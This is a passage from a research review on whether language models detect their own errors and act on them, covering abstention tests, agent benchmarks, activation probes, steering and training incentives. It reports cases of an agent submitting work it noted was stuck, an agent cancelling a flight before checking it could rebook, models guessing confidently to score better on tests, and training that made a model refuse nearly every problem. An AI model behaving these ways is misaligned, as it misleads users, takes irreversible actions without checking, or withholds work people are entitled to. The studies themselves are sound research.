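Misleading clues about difficulty also contributed. Several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions. Almost 30% of the question features that predicted delegation were misleading in this way. In these cases the models may have responded to how hard a question looked, much as people rely on how familiar one sounds. The models' confidence may also have changed between the two tests. When they chose to answer, they gave a different answer from before nearly 30% of the time, so entropy from the first test was an imperfect measure of their confidence during the game.

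A technical objection is that the model could delegate simply because no answer is very probable. It chooses between printing an answer and printing the symbol for "delegate", so that symbol could be the most probable output without any process supervising the choice. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first printed only its decision and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The link between entropy and delegation weakened but generally remained in the models he tested.

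### Avoiding an answer the model gave before

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, concerns control over the answer itself. He showed a model a question from the earlier test, told it, truthfully or falsely, that its answer had been wrong, and asked for a different answer. He did not show it the earlier answer, so the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid that answer.

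Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman compared the game with a version in which he said only that the earlier response had been lost. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers in that version and 60% in the game. The increase is 40 points out of a possible 80, so the model scores 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that Ackerman could not explain by random choice, added noise or a preference for implausible options.

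The models changed too few answers despite clear instructions, which looks like a failure of control. However, they changed their answers more when they had been uncertain. Ackerman finds this puzzling, because a confident model should be best able to predict its earlier answer and avoid it. The models may have given some weight to their own confidence and less to a message that was sometimes false. Similarly, a student who is sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia may repeat that answer even after being told it is wrong.

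### Supplying the assessment from outside

If models fail because their monitoring is poor, telling them how accurate they are should help. Wang (2026) tested this in *MIRROR* with 16 models, using tasks that each required skills from two subjects. Wang called a subject weak for a model if the model's accuracy in it was below that model's own median, and measured the share of weak-subject parts in which the model went ahead without help and got the answer wrong.

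| Condition | Unaided and wrong, weak subjects |
|---|---|
| No information about its accuracy | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
| It also gets instructions on how to use them | 51.4% |
| An outside program decides which parts it may answer | 14.3% |

Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control. The second row supports this, since the models had the information and didn't use it. Moon's smaller models also didn't use a probability printed in the prompt. But a score for a whole subject doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and a model with no incentive to avoid errors has no incentive to act on the score. Adding instructions reduced the failures, but only modestly.

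The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that stops a model from answering in its weak subjects will reduce wrong answers there whatever their cause. The program also blocked many good answers, since the model would not have failed 38.7% of the parts it was stopped from answering.

Wang also reports an index of the gap between knowing and doing, which was negative for 13 of the 16 models. A negative value is supposed to mean that a model knows better than it acts. The formula takes the difference between a model's accuracy in two question formats and subtracts the share of non-failures. A model that never failed would therefore get a strongly negative value, so the index cannot show that the models know better than they act.

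### Agents that can ask for help

Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks, such as editing code or booking travel. They can often ask the user a question instead of guessing, and a wrong guess can waste hours of work.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential pieces of information, or made them unclear, in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent could ask a simulated colleague, who gave the missing information only when asked about one of these gaps. The table shows the results for the 150 database tasks, counting a task as passed if the agent succeeded in any of three attempts.

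| Model | Passed, all information supplied | Passed, had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |

The agents asked more often than the drop in passes suggests, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each gap, independent of the others, it will resolve all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time.

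The agents seem to have failed for different reasons. Trinh and colleagues used another model to classify over 3,600 failures based on the agents' reasoning and actions. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing, which is a failure of monitoring. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed that something was missing. In 45% of its failures in the category the paper labels "alignment", it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

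This is the closest any of these tests comes to showing a model that detects an error and still answers. But the 45% is a share of only one category of failures. Submitting may also have been reasonable by then, because a wrong submission scored no worse than none. The more serious fault would be failing to ask earlier. Opus asked about most of the gaps in the database tasks but only 34.6% of those in the programming tasks, where nearly three quarters of its questions were irrelevant, so some of its failures may have come from not knowing what to ask.

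*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one task, but in the other a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting records, means it should refuse or ask. An agent passes only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random scores at most 25%. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

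Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the five models that kept nearly all their answers in Cacioli's battery. A general inability to hold back does not explain that behaviour. However, the two tests require different kinds of monitoring. An agent can find a missing detail by reading the instructions, but to withdraw a wrong answer it has to judge the limits of its own knowledge.

Liu and colleagues also describe agents that recognised the problem too late. One cancelled a flight, found that it could not make the new booking, and then reported the difficulty. Its final message came too late to prevent the cancellation, although it looks like good monitoring. Monitoring failed if the agent's doubt arose only after it cancelled, whereas control failed if the doubt arose before. A record of what the agent had read before it cancelled would help to decide between the two.

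Simpler tests suggest that models often recognise an ambiguous question only when asked to look for ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" Most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but the models requested clarification at most about 5% of the time when asked to answer them. Many also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so the 60% to 80% figure overstates how well they recognised ambiguity. In the answering task, the prompt told the models to answer the question, so they had to depart from their instructions to ask for clarification.

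Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, have a similar problem. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as the period or the country from users' requests. The three agents they tested usually showed no sign of noticing. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, these reports lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because agents mainly noticed the worst omissions, where a guess was least likely to be good enough.

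*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that when the user's goal is unclear, agents' success rate would rise by about 15 percentage points if their questions were answered. All these results may already be out of date for the best agents, because the newest models in any of these tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were available by May 2026.

### What a decisive test needs

To show that a model detects its errors and still answers, a tester must measure the model's confidence independently of its decision to answer, give it a real option to abstain, and include questions on which abstaining is better than answering. The table shows how well the main tests meet these conditions.

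| Test | Independent confidence | Option to abstain or get help | Abstaining or asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli, keep or withdraw | No, only decisions | Yes | No payoffs in the sample questions |
| Cacioli, hints | No | Yes | On few questions for accurate models |
| Ackerman, Delegate Game | Yes, from an earlier test | Yes | Yes, when the teammate is more likely to be right |
| Wang, scores by subject | Only for whole subjects | Yes | Unclear |
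| Su and Cardie | Yes, a separate judgment | Not offered in the prompt | No payoffs |
| Trinh and colleagues | Only from the agent's reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, paired tasks | No | Yes | Yes |

The Delegate Game comes closest to showing a complete separation of monitoring from control, but its results look more like a weak link between the two combined with a low confidence threshold for answering.

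The confidence measure should come from a separate run in which the model has to answer every question. It should include output probabilities as well as ratings, since the two can differ. It must also separate right answers from wrong ones on the test questions, because a model can't fail to use a signal it doesn't have. The test needs at least a few dozen wrong answers from each model. Otherwise, two wrong answers could determine the result, as they did for Sonnet on the number task.

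A model has a real option to abstain only if it understands the option and can choose it. The tester should swap the labels, as Hou and colleagues did, and include some questions that no model could answer. If the model never abstains even on those, it may have misunderstood the option.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that makes abstaining worthwhile in the same way as the one Moon used. For a threshold *τ*, a right answer scores 1 − *τ*, a wrong answer loses *τ*, and abstaining scores zero. With *τ* at 0.85, a hundred answers that each have a 40% chance of being right would lose 45 points on average, while a hundred with a 95% chance would gain 10. The test should include many questions of both kinds, and the tester should repeat it with several thresholds.

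Suppose a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, but the model answers 95% of the questions at every threshold. If it is at least as confident about the few questions it declines as about the rest, its decisions do not follow its confidence. If it declines the questions it is least confident about, its decisions do follow its confidence, but its criterion for answering is far too low and doesn't change with the penalty. The tester could then tell the model the probability that each answer is right, as Moon did. If the model still answers nearly everything, it has trouble using the rule even when it doesn't have to assess itself. If it now abstains correctly, it can use the rule, so its problem is applying its own confidence to the decision.

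## Whether information inside a model counts as monitoring

The main objection to describing language models as having monitoring without control is that perhaps only researchers use the information about a model's errors. They can train a classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is wrong, and the classifier may succeed even if no part of the model makes a similar calculation. A model that answers despite this information may therefore be less like a person who ignores a doubt than like a patient who doesn't feel an infection that a blood test can reveal.

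### Decodable, reportable and used

Three claims about information inside a model need separate evidence. The information is *decodable* if a trained classifier can extract it from the model's activations, *reportable* if the model can output it when prompted for it, and *used* if it affects what the model does, such as whether it answers.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
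| The information is decodable | A classifier reads it correctly on new questions | The classifier may combine numbers that nothing in the model combines |
| The model can report it | The model's reports match its activations | The model may work out the report from the text, as an outsider could |
| The decision uses it | Changing the information changes the decision | An artificial change may have effects that the information normally lacks |

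The usual classifier is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights that best separate two groups of labelled examples, such as right and wrong answers, and then test the probe on new examples. People who know the right answers supply the labels, which the model did not have when it answered.

A model's decision can also depend on information that probes fail to find. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments by Nadaf on 72 combinations of task and model. In five combinations, adding a pattern of activations steered the model's output, even though three decoding methods had failed to read the answer from the activations. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

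### Questions without answers, and right answers left unsaid

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, asked three language models questions about short texts, including some that the texts did not answer. The models usually answered these unanswerable questions too. The researchers then trained a linear probe on 800 examples to detect unanswerable questions from the model's last layer at the first word of its reply.

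The table shows F1 scores for one of the models, Flan-UL2, on three sets of questions. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions detected with the share of detections that were correct, and 100 is perfect. The hint was a line in the prompt about what to do if a question had no answer.

| Question set | Model's replies, no hint | Model's replies, hint | Probe, no hint | Probe, hint | Calling every question unanswerable |
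|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 67 |
| Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 82 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 57 |

The last column shows that the probe's 87.3 on Natural Questions is weak evidence, because most of those questions were unanswerable. On the other two sets, the probe clearly found information about whether a question could be answered. The hint greatly improved the model's replies but hardly affected the probe, so the information was present without the hint, and the hint changed how the model used it. This looks like a change in control, but it doesn't prove that control was faulty before, since the prompt without the hint only told the model to answer.

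Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether the model used the information. They erased from Flan-UL2's last layer everything that a linear probe could use to detect unanswerable questions. Without the hint, the model's score on SQuAD fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while the share of answerable questions it got exactly right fell only from 87.1% to 82.0%. So the model had been using some of the information, though not enough to stop it from answering many unanswerable questions. But because a model computes its word probabilities directly from the last layer, the researchers may have erased something close to the decision itself rather than an assessment on which the decision depended.

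Detecting that a text lacks the answer is also different from doubting one's own answer. A follow-up, *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), separates the two in models' activations. It found that, at every model size tested, output confidence was a poor predictor of whether a question had an answer.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied errors of fact and reasoning in four small models. Their probes worked best at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one version of Mistral 7B, the probe separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on output probabilities.

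Orgad and colleagues then had the models answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, and by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions for which the model had no preference for the right answer. They conclude that a model can encode which answer is right and still give a wrong one. But the probe was trained on labelled answers. The activations contained enough information to make a better choice, but the model itself may never have judged which answer was right. The same reservation applies to *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026). In one of its tasks, a probe found the right answer in 74% of the trials that a model got wrong, where guessing would succeed in about 2%.

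If a model had a single signal for "this is probably wrong", a probe that found it should work on any task. Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one task and tested on another rarely did better than output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found several nearly unrelated directions in models' activations that predict errors, each suited to particular kinds of questions. These results make a general mechanism for detecting errors less likely, but they don't rule out monitoring, since people's judgments about their own memory also correlate only weakly with each other.

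### What models can learn to report about their activations

In neurofeedback experiments, people see a score calculated from their own brain activity and try to change the score. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this method for versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*.

They started with sentences in which somebody describes moral or immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they calculated a weighted sum of the model's activations and labelled the sentence 1 if the sum was above the median and 0 if below. They showed the model up to 256 labelled sentences, told it that the label measured "the activation of your brain", and asked for the label of a new sentence. They repeated this with different sets of weights, or *directions*. One direction separated moral from immoral sentences. The others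 were principal components, which are ranked by how much the activations vary along them.

The models were more accurate when given more examples. They did best on the moral direction, and better on components with a lot of variation than on those with little. A classifier with full access to the activations was much more accurate, so these models could report only part of what researchers could decode.

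Li and colleagues also asked the models to produce activations that matched a given label. The models could do this to some extent by choosing what sentence to write, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence. To measure how selective the models were, the researchers divided the effect on the intended direction by the average effect on all the directions. On average, this ratio was above 1 for the components they tested up to the 32nd, and below 1 for the 128th and the 512th. They conclude that the models can selectively shift somewhere between 32 and 128 of the several thousand dimensions of their activations. The range is wide because they tested no components between the 32nd and the 128th.

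A correct report doesn't show that the model read its own activations. The label depends on the activations, which depend on the sentence, so a model could succeed by noticing that most sentences labelled 1 describe decent behaviour, as could a person who had never seen the activations. Li and colleagues accept that their method reveals no ability beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt. A stronger test would give the same labelled sentences to a second model of similar ability. If the first model predicted its own labels better than the second model, it would have some access to its activations that an outsider lacks.

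None of these directions represented uncertainty, so the experiment didn't test how well a model can report doubt. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* comes closer to testing this by comparing the confidence that Llama 3.1 8B states with how uncertain the model is between the answer options in a separate run. The two matched better than chance even before any special training. Training the model only to choose between answering and delegating improved the match, although this training didn't mention confidence ratings. The model's confidence reports and its decisions to delegate therefore seem to draw on some of the same information.

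### Changing the information to see whether the decision changes

The 2026 paper *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* identifies directions in the model's activations that track how uncertain its answer probabilities are on multiple-choice questions. The same directions were informative on other sets of questions, and also when the model stated its confidence or decided whether to delegate. Steering the activations along these directions changed how often the model delegated.

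Removing the directions had weaker and more selective effects than steering along them. Steering can show that a signal can affect a decision, but removal is a better test of whether the model relies on that signal. The model may have other copies of the information, or may delegate partly for other reasons. Even so, it is hard to object that only the researcher uses the signal in this model.

Another limitation of steering is that a successful intervention shows only that a decision is sensitive to a signal. The tester still has to show that the signal tracks errors when nobody interferes. In experiments reported in *Nudgeability* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence of doubt or confidence into a model's reasoning, then let the model decide whether to answer or delegate. Across 18 combinations of open-weight model and task, delegation rates differed by a median of 20.6 percentage points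 between the two sentences. But only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's real ability to solve the problem, two percentage points more than if the changes had fallen on problems at random.

The direction researchers choose to change also matters. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions in three models while holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and layer, the best direction for reading truthfulness or sentiment was not the best for changing it.

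Suppose one activation is higher both for questions a model can't answer and for long questions, while a second activation depends only on length. The best probe for whether the model can answer subtracts the second from the first, which cancels out the effect of length. Steering along the probe's direction would then also change the second activation, which has nothing to do with whether the model can answer. If this steering fails to change the model's decision, the decision may still use the information in the first activation.

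Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards "unknown" on factual questions, with "I don't know" allowed. They asked each question six times. Among questions that a model never got right, steering raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points when the model kept changing its answer, but by only 2 to 5 points when it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time. One interpretation is that models have a usable signal of uncertainty for the first kind of error but not the second, much like Koriat and Goldsmith's students with deceptive questions. A simpler interpretation is that steering makes "I don't know" somewhat more probable on every question, so it overtakes the less probable answers first, without any process that detects errors.

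### First-order and second-order confidence

Even if a language model uses information about its uncertainty, that information may just be its evidence for the answer. In that case, the language model would not have the separate meta level that Nelson and Narens require, which contains a model of the object level. Neuroscientists debate a similar question about people, which Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw addressed in 2017.

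In a *first-order* account, people base their confidence on the same evidence as their choice. A person who sees dots drifting slightly to the left says "left" and is slightly confident. In a *second-order* account, a partly separate process evaluates the choice, using some information that the choice did not depend on.

The two accounts differ most clearly on errors. On the first-order account, a person who chooses the better-supported of two options can't have confidence below 50%, because she would then have chosen the other. On the second-order account, she could judge her choice only 20% likely to be right, as when somebody realises that she has just pressed the wrong button.

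The simplest first-order account of a language model's verbal confidence is that it is a readout of the model's output probabilities. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The probabilities of the words in the model's answers explained only 8.4% of the variation in its verbal confidence, and its activations just after the answer explained much more.

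They also found that the model prepares its confidence rating before it reaches the instructions to give one. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break and then the rating instructions. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the later instructions. Yet the rating changed when they steered those activations or replaced them with activations from another question. Replacing a confident answer's line-break activations with those of a doubtful answer lowered the model's confidence.

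In the same experiments, probes could still decode both the model's confidence and whether its answer was right at the token just after the line break. Steering at that token had no effect on the rating, so the information there was apparently unused.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues favour a second-order account, and Kumaran's later results with Gemma 4 support part of it. The AUROC for predicting later abstention from the model's activations was 0.68 at the end of the question and 0.94 just after the answer, so most of the signal that predicts abstention forms once there is an answer to evaluate. The direction that best predicted abstention was almost exactly at right angles to the one that best predicted correctness.

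That last result fits poorly with the idea that the model checks its answer for errors. Second-order theories are attractive because a separate process could detect mistakes that the original evidence didn't reveal. In Gemma 3, however, output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than verbal confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.71. And in Kumaran's tests, the part of verbal confidence that output probabilities could not predict barely helped predict whether answers were correct. So the evidence favours a partly separate process, but that process may assess how ready the model is to stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right.

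The question also stays open because output probabilities imperfectly measure the evidence behind an answer. When a model can phrase its answer freely, it may divide its probability between "New York", "New York City" and "NYC". Each wording can then have a low probability, even if the model's activations strongly favour the city. Verbal confidence could therefore be a direct readout of those activations, as in a first-order account, and still correlate weakly with the probability of the words. The problem is harder for models that reason at length, because their uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning.

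### Recognition that shows only on the skin

People can also carry information that they can't report. In 1985, Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio reported on two patients whose brain damage had left them unable to recognise familiar faces, a condition called prosopagnosia. They measured the patients' skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. It rose more in response to the faces of people the patients had known than to the faces of strangers, although the patients could not say who the familiar people were or that they knew them.

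These patients' nervous systems distinguished familiar faces from unfamiliar ones, but the patients could not use that information in their reports, so it would be odd to say that they sensed the familiarity and ignored it. Information can therefore be decodable, and even affect the body, without being available for deciding what to say.

The comparison with a probe is imperfect, and the difference favours sceptics about models. The patient's own nervous system produced the skin response that the researchers recorded, whereas a probe's output is a sum that researchers designed, and the model may never compute anything like it.

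### Two positions and a test between them

Some researchers would say that a model with a decodable signal of its errors has monitoring, and that control fails when it answers anyway. The best support for this comes from Slobodkin and colleagues, who added a one-line hint to the prompt. With the hint, the models recognised most unanswerable questions, so the information must have been in a form they could use. Liu and colleagues describe definitions of metacognition that fit this position, including one that treats it as evaluating competence from internal representations.

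On the other view, information that nothing in the model reads isn't monitoring. Even Nelson and Narens's spylike mechanism, which controls nothing, receives information about the system it monitors. A model's activations also contain much that nobody would call self-knowledge, such as the length of the question.

The second position is right about probes. If the only evidence is that a classifier can predict the model's errors, "monitoring without control" is too strong a description. It becomes reasonable once another process in the same model has been shown to use the signal the classifier detects, even if the decision to answer does not depend on that signal. The process that produces confidence ratings is the obvious candidate.

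A tester could check this with a model that answers nearly everything but has an internal signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The tester would give the model a question, followed by an instruction either to rate its chance of answering correctly or to choose between answering and saying "I don't know". Since the instruction comes last, the activations over the question are identical under both instructions. The tester would then swap the signal between questions where it is high and questions where it is low.

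| Rating changes | Decision changes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Monitoring without control |
| No | No | The model doesn't read the signal, so it is not monitoring |
| Yes | Yes | The signal reaches both, and wrong answers come from a weak link or a low criterion |
| No | Yes | The decision uses information that the model can't report |

Swapping is better than adding a large artificial push because both values occur naturally. The tester would have to swap every copy of the signal, since a remaining copy could hide the signal's effect. The tester would also have to record both the final choice and the probability of "I don't know". A model with a very low criterion may keep answering after the swap even if its decision depends on the signal, but a small rise in that probability would reveal the dependence.

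The results for Gemma 3 so far belong in the third row, although they come from separate experiments. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues changed its ratings by changing its activations, and Kumaran and colleagues changed its abstentions in a similar way. Llama 3.1 70B would be a better candidate for the first two rows because it hardly ever abstained in their study, while Gemma 3 abstains fairly often.

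## What changes the decision to answer

Researchers can also locate a fault by finding out what repairs it. If new incentives or an outside rule improve a model's choice of which answers to withhold, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before, the fault was in control. If the choice improves only when the model's confidence gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones, the fault was in monitoring.

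### Tests that reward guessing

On most tests of language models, the best confidence criterion for answering is zero, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is why models still give confident false answers after post-training. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by their scores on prominent tests, and a model that guesses when uncertain outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

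They think that a few extra tests of honesty cannot outweigh all this, so they want the main tests to penalise errors and to state the penalty in each question. A wrong answer would lose one, three or nine points for a confidence threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%. Some exams for people work this way, including India's JEE, and the American SAT once did. If the penalty is not stated, no single model is best, because a heavier penalty favours models that abstain more often.

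In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects a simple fix for hallucination. Each of four models answered 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then compared its two answers, and the system gave the first if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The table is calculated from the published scores with no penalty and with a penalty of one point.

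| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones from all four models. A developer who looked only at the share of right answers would still reject it, because that share fell for every model. When each wrong answer was penalized one point, every model scored higher with the check.

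The check imposed a stricter criterion for answering from outside the model, and it filtered out a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. For Gemini, the share of given answers that were right rose from 72% to 87%. But the second attempt supplied information that a model answering once does not have, so the result doesn't show that the models had doubts and ignored them.

Stating the one-point penalty in the question, without any check, also raised every model's penalised score, by 0.03 to 0.20 points per question. This is a change in control, because the statement gives no information about which answers are wrong. When the stated penalty was three or nine points, all four models still scored below zero without the check and would have done better to abstain every time.

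A smaller comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives clearer evidence that a model's criterion for answering can move. On the ordinary version of the same test, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. When the instructions told it never to abstain, it got 21.8% right and declined only 1.5%, so that one instruction moved its criterion almost to zero. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the answers it had been withholding were right, compared with 43% of those it had given, so it had chosen well which answers to withhold.

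OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined most of these questions, which put it behind the older o4-mini on accuracy. Test scores may give developers an incentive to build models that guess, but scores alone don't determine which models they release.

### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology*, argue that language models give false answers because of their architecture. They write that a model must always produce a next token, and that its probabilities reflect how common a wording is in the training text, not whether the model knows something. If they are right, incentives could change the style of the errors but not their cause. In their experiments, a separate program, the Licensing Oracle, stopped all the false answers by checking each claim against a structured store of facts and forcing the system to abstain when the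 check failed.

The first part of this argument fails because a model that has to write something can write "I don't know". The second part is hard to reconcile with GPT-5-mini's selective abstentions, or with the experiments in which steering Gemma's activations changed how often it declined. The Licensing Oracle does not help decide the question, because a checker that has the facts will stop false answers whether monitoring, control or both failed.

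Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is stronger for errors that the model's confidence doesn't reflect. The students Koriat and Goldsmith tested lost money on deceptive questions despite a strong incentive not to, and a penalty would help just as little with a model that is confidently wrong.

Another weakness is that the argument about leaderboards rests on developers' incentives. The experiment with four models shows which scoring rule would favour a check on errors, but not that any model came to guess because of a test.

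Stating the stakes doesn't always make models abstain more, either. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that 11 leading models hardly ever abstained on questions in mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, even when the prompt stated that an error would cost 100 points. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models may have been that sure, since they could reason their way to an answer, or they may have had doubts and ignored them. Abstention rates would stay flat in either case, so telling the two apart requires a separate measure of confidence. Kalai and colleagues' four models did abstain more as the stakes rose, but their questions were about obscure facts, where a doubt may be easier to detect.

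### Rewarding abstention in training

Developers can also build the incentive into training. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes replies that beat the group's average more likely. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only right answers improved accuracy but eliminated abstention.

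*TruthRL* (2025) gives one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and minus one for a wrong answer. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, this fixes the best criterion at 0.50, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above that. TruthRL cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% in one comparison. It also raised the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones from 5.3% to 37.2%. If both pairs of figures come from the same test, abstentions rose from about 8% to 24% and right answers from about 49% to 57%. In that case, the model must also have become better at answering, because abstaining more cannot increase the number of right answers.

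Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separated the effect of choosing well which answers to withhold from the effect of answering better. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. If it withholds 30 answers, 25 of them wrong, 15 errors remain among 70 answers, so the error rate falls from 40% to 21%. If training has also corrected five of the remaining wrong answers, only 10 errors remain, and the rate falls to 14%.

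Three models were trained with TruthRL's method and tested on three sets of factual questions. For comparison, an outside rule withheld the same number of answers from the original version of each model. The table shows the average share of withheld answers that would have been wrong.

| What decided which answers to withhold | Withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Outside rule using the original model's output probabilities | 59.5% |
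| Outside rule using semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| The model itself, after TruthRL training | 84.3% |

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Using this measure to decide whether to answer worked as well as relying on the trained model's decisions. The training's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered the error rate by about five percentage points.

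Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and used a probe of the models' activations to decide when to abstain. When both methods answered the same number of questions, this method's error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, though it was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The probe also let them choose how many answers to withhold. When they retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed. The reward therefore set a criterion that developers could not easily adjust.

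### When training makes a model abstain on everything

Penalising errors in training can also move the criterion without making the model more selective. KARL attributes this to questions the model cannot yet answer. Its replies to them are all wrong answers or abstentions, so the abstentions always score above the group's average. The model never receives the reward for a right answer on these questions, and it drifts towards abstaining on everything.

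*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows that the penalty for errors during training can determine whether a model answers almost every question or almost none. The experiment used a small Qwen model that solved about 70% of a set of school mathematics problems. At that success rate, answers score zero on average when each error loses 2.34 points. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the problems. After training with a quarter of the 2.34-point penalty, it abstained on 1% in one run and 3% in another. After training with four times the 2.34-point penalty, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

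Under the heaviest penalty, an answer is worth giving if it is at least 90% likely to be right, so most of those easy problems were probably worth answering. The penalty had pushed the model from answering almost everything to answering almost nothing. The "race" in the title is between this pressure to abstain and the model's improvement. When the penalty for an error was 2.9 points, the model kept answering, because within 40 training steps its accuracy had passed the 75% at which answering is worthwhile.

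*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) calls its results a "dynamical caveat" to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Once the model abstains in every reply to a question, all the replies get the same score, so none beats the average and training has no signal to reverse the change. The paper's proposed fix resembles a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues, which rewards right answers and, separately, accurate confidence ratings. The second reward uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model always answers, and somebody else can later apply a threshold to its ratings.

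A correct answer has to count for more than the confidence rating. If the rating counted for twice as much, a model with a 30% chance of being right would expect 0.30 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 points from an honest attempt. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which would earn zero points.

This kind of training targets monitoring and leaves control to an outside threshold. Moon tested such a threshold on the smaller models that had ignored the threshold in their instructions. Each model judged in a new conversation whether its earlier answer was correct, and Moon rescaled these judgments using labelled answers. Raising the threshold then always reduced the number of answers, which it had not done when the models decided for themselves. At 50%, the outside threshold clearly did better than a prompt that simply offered "I abstain" as a reply, but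 at 75% the advantage was uncertain. When Moon fitted the rescaling on one set of questions and applied it to another, the outside threshold did worse than that prompt at 75%, so an outside threshold improves control only to the extent that the model's confidence is calibrated for the questions being asked.

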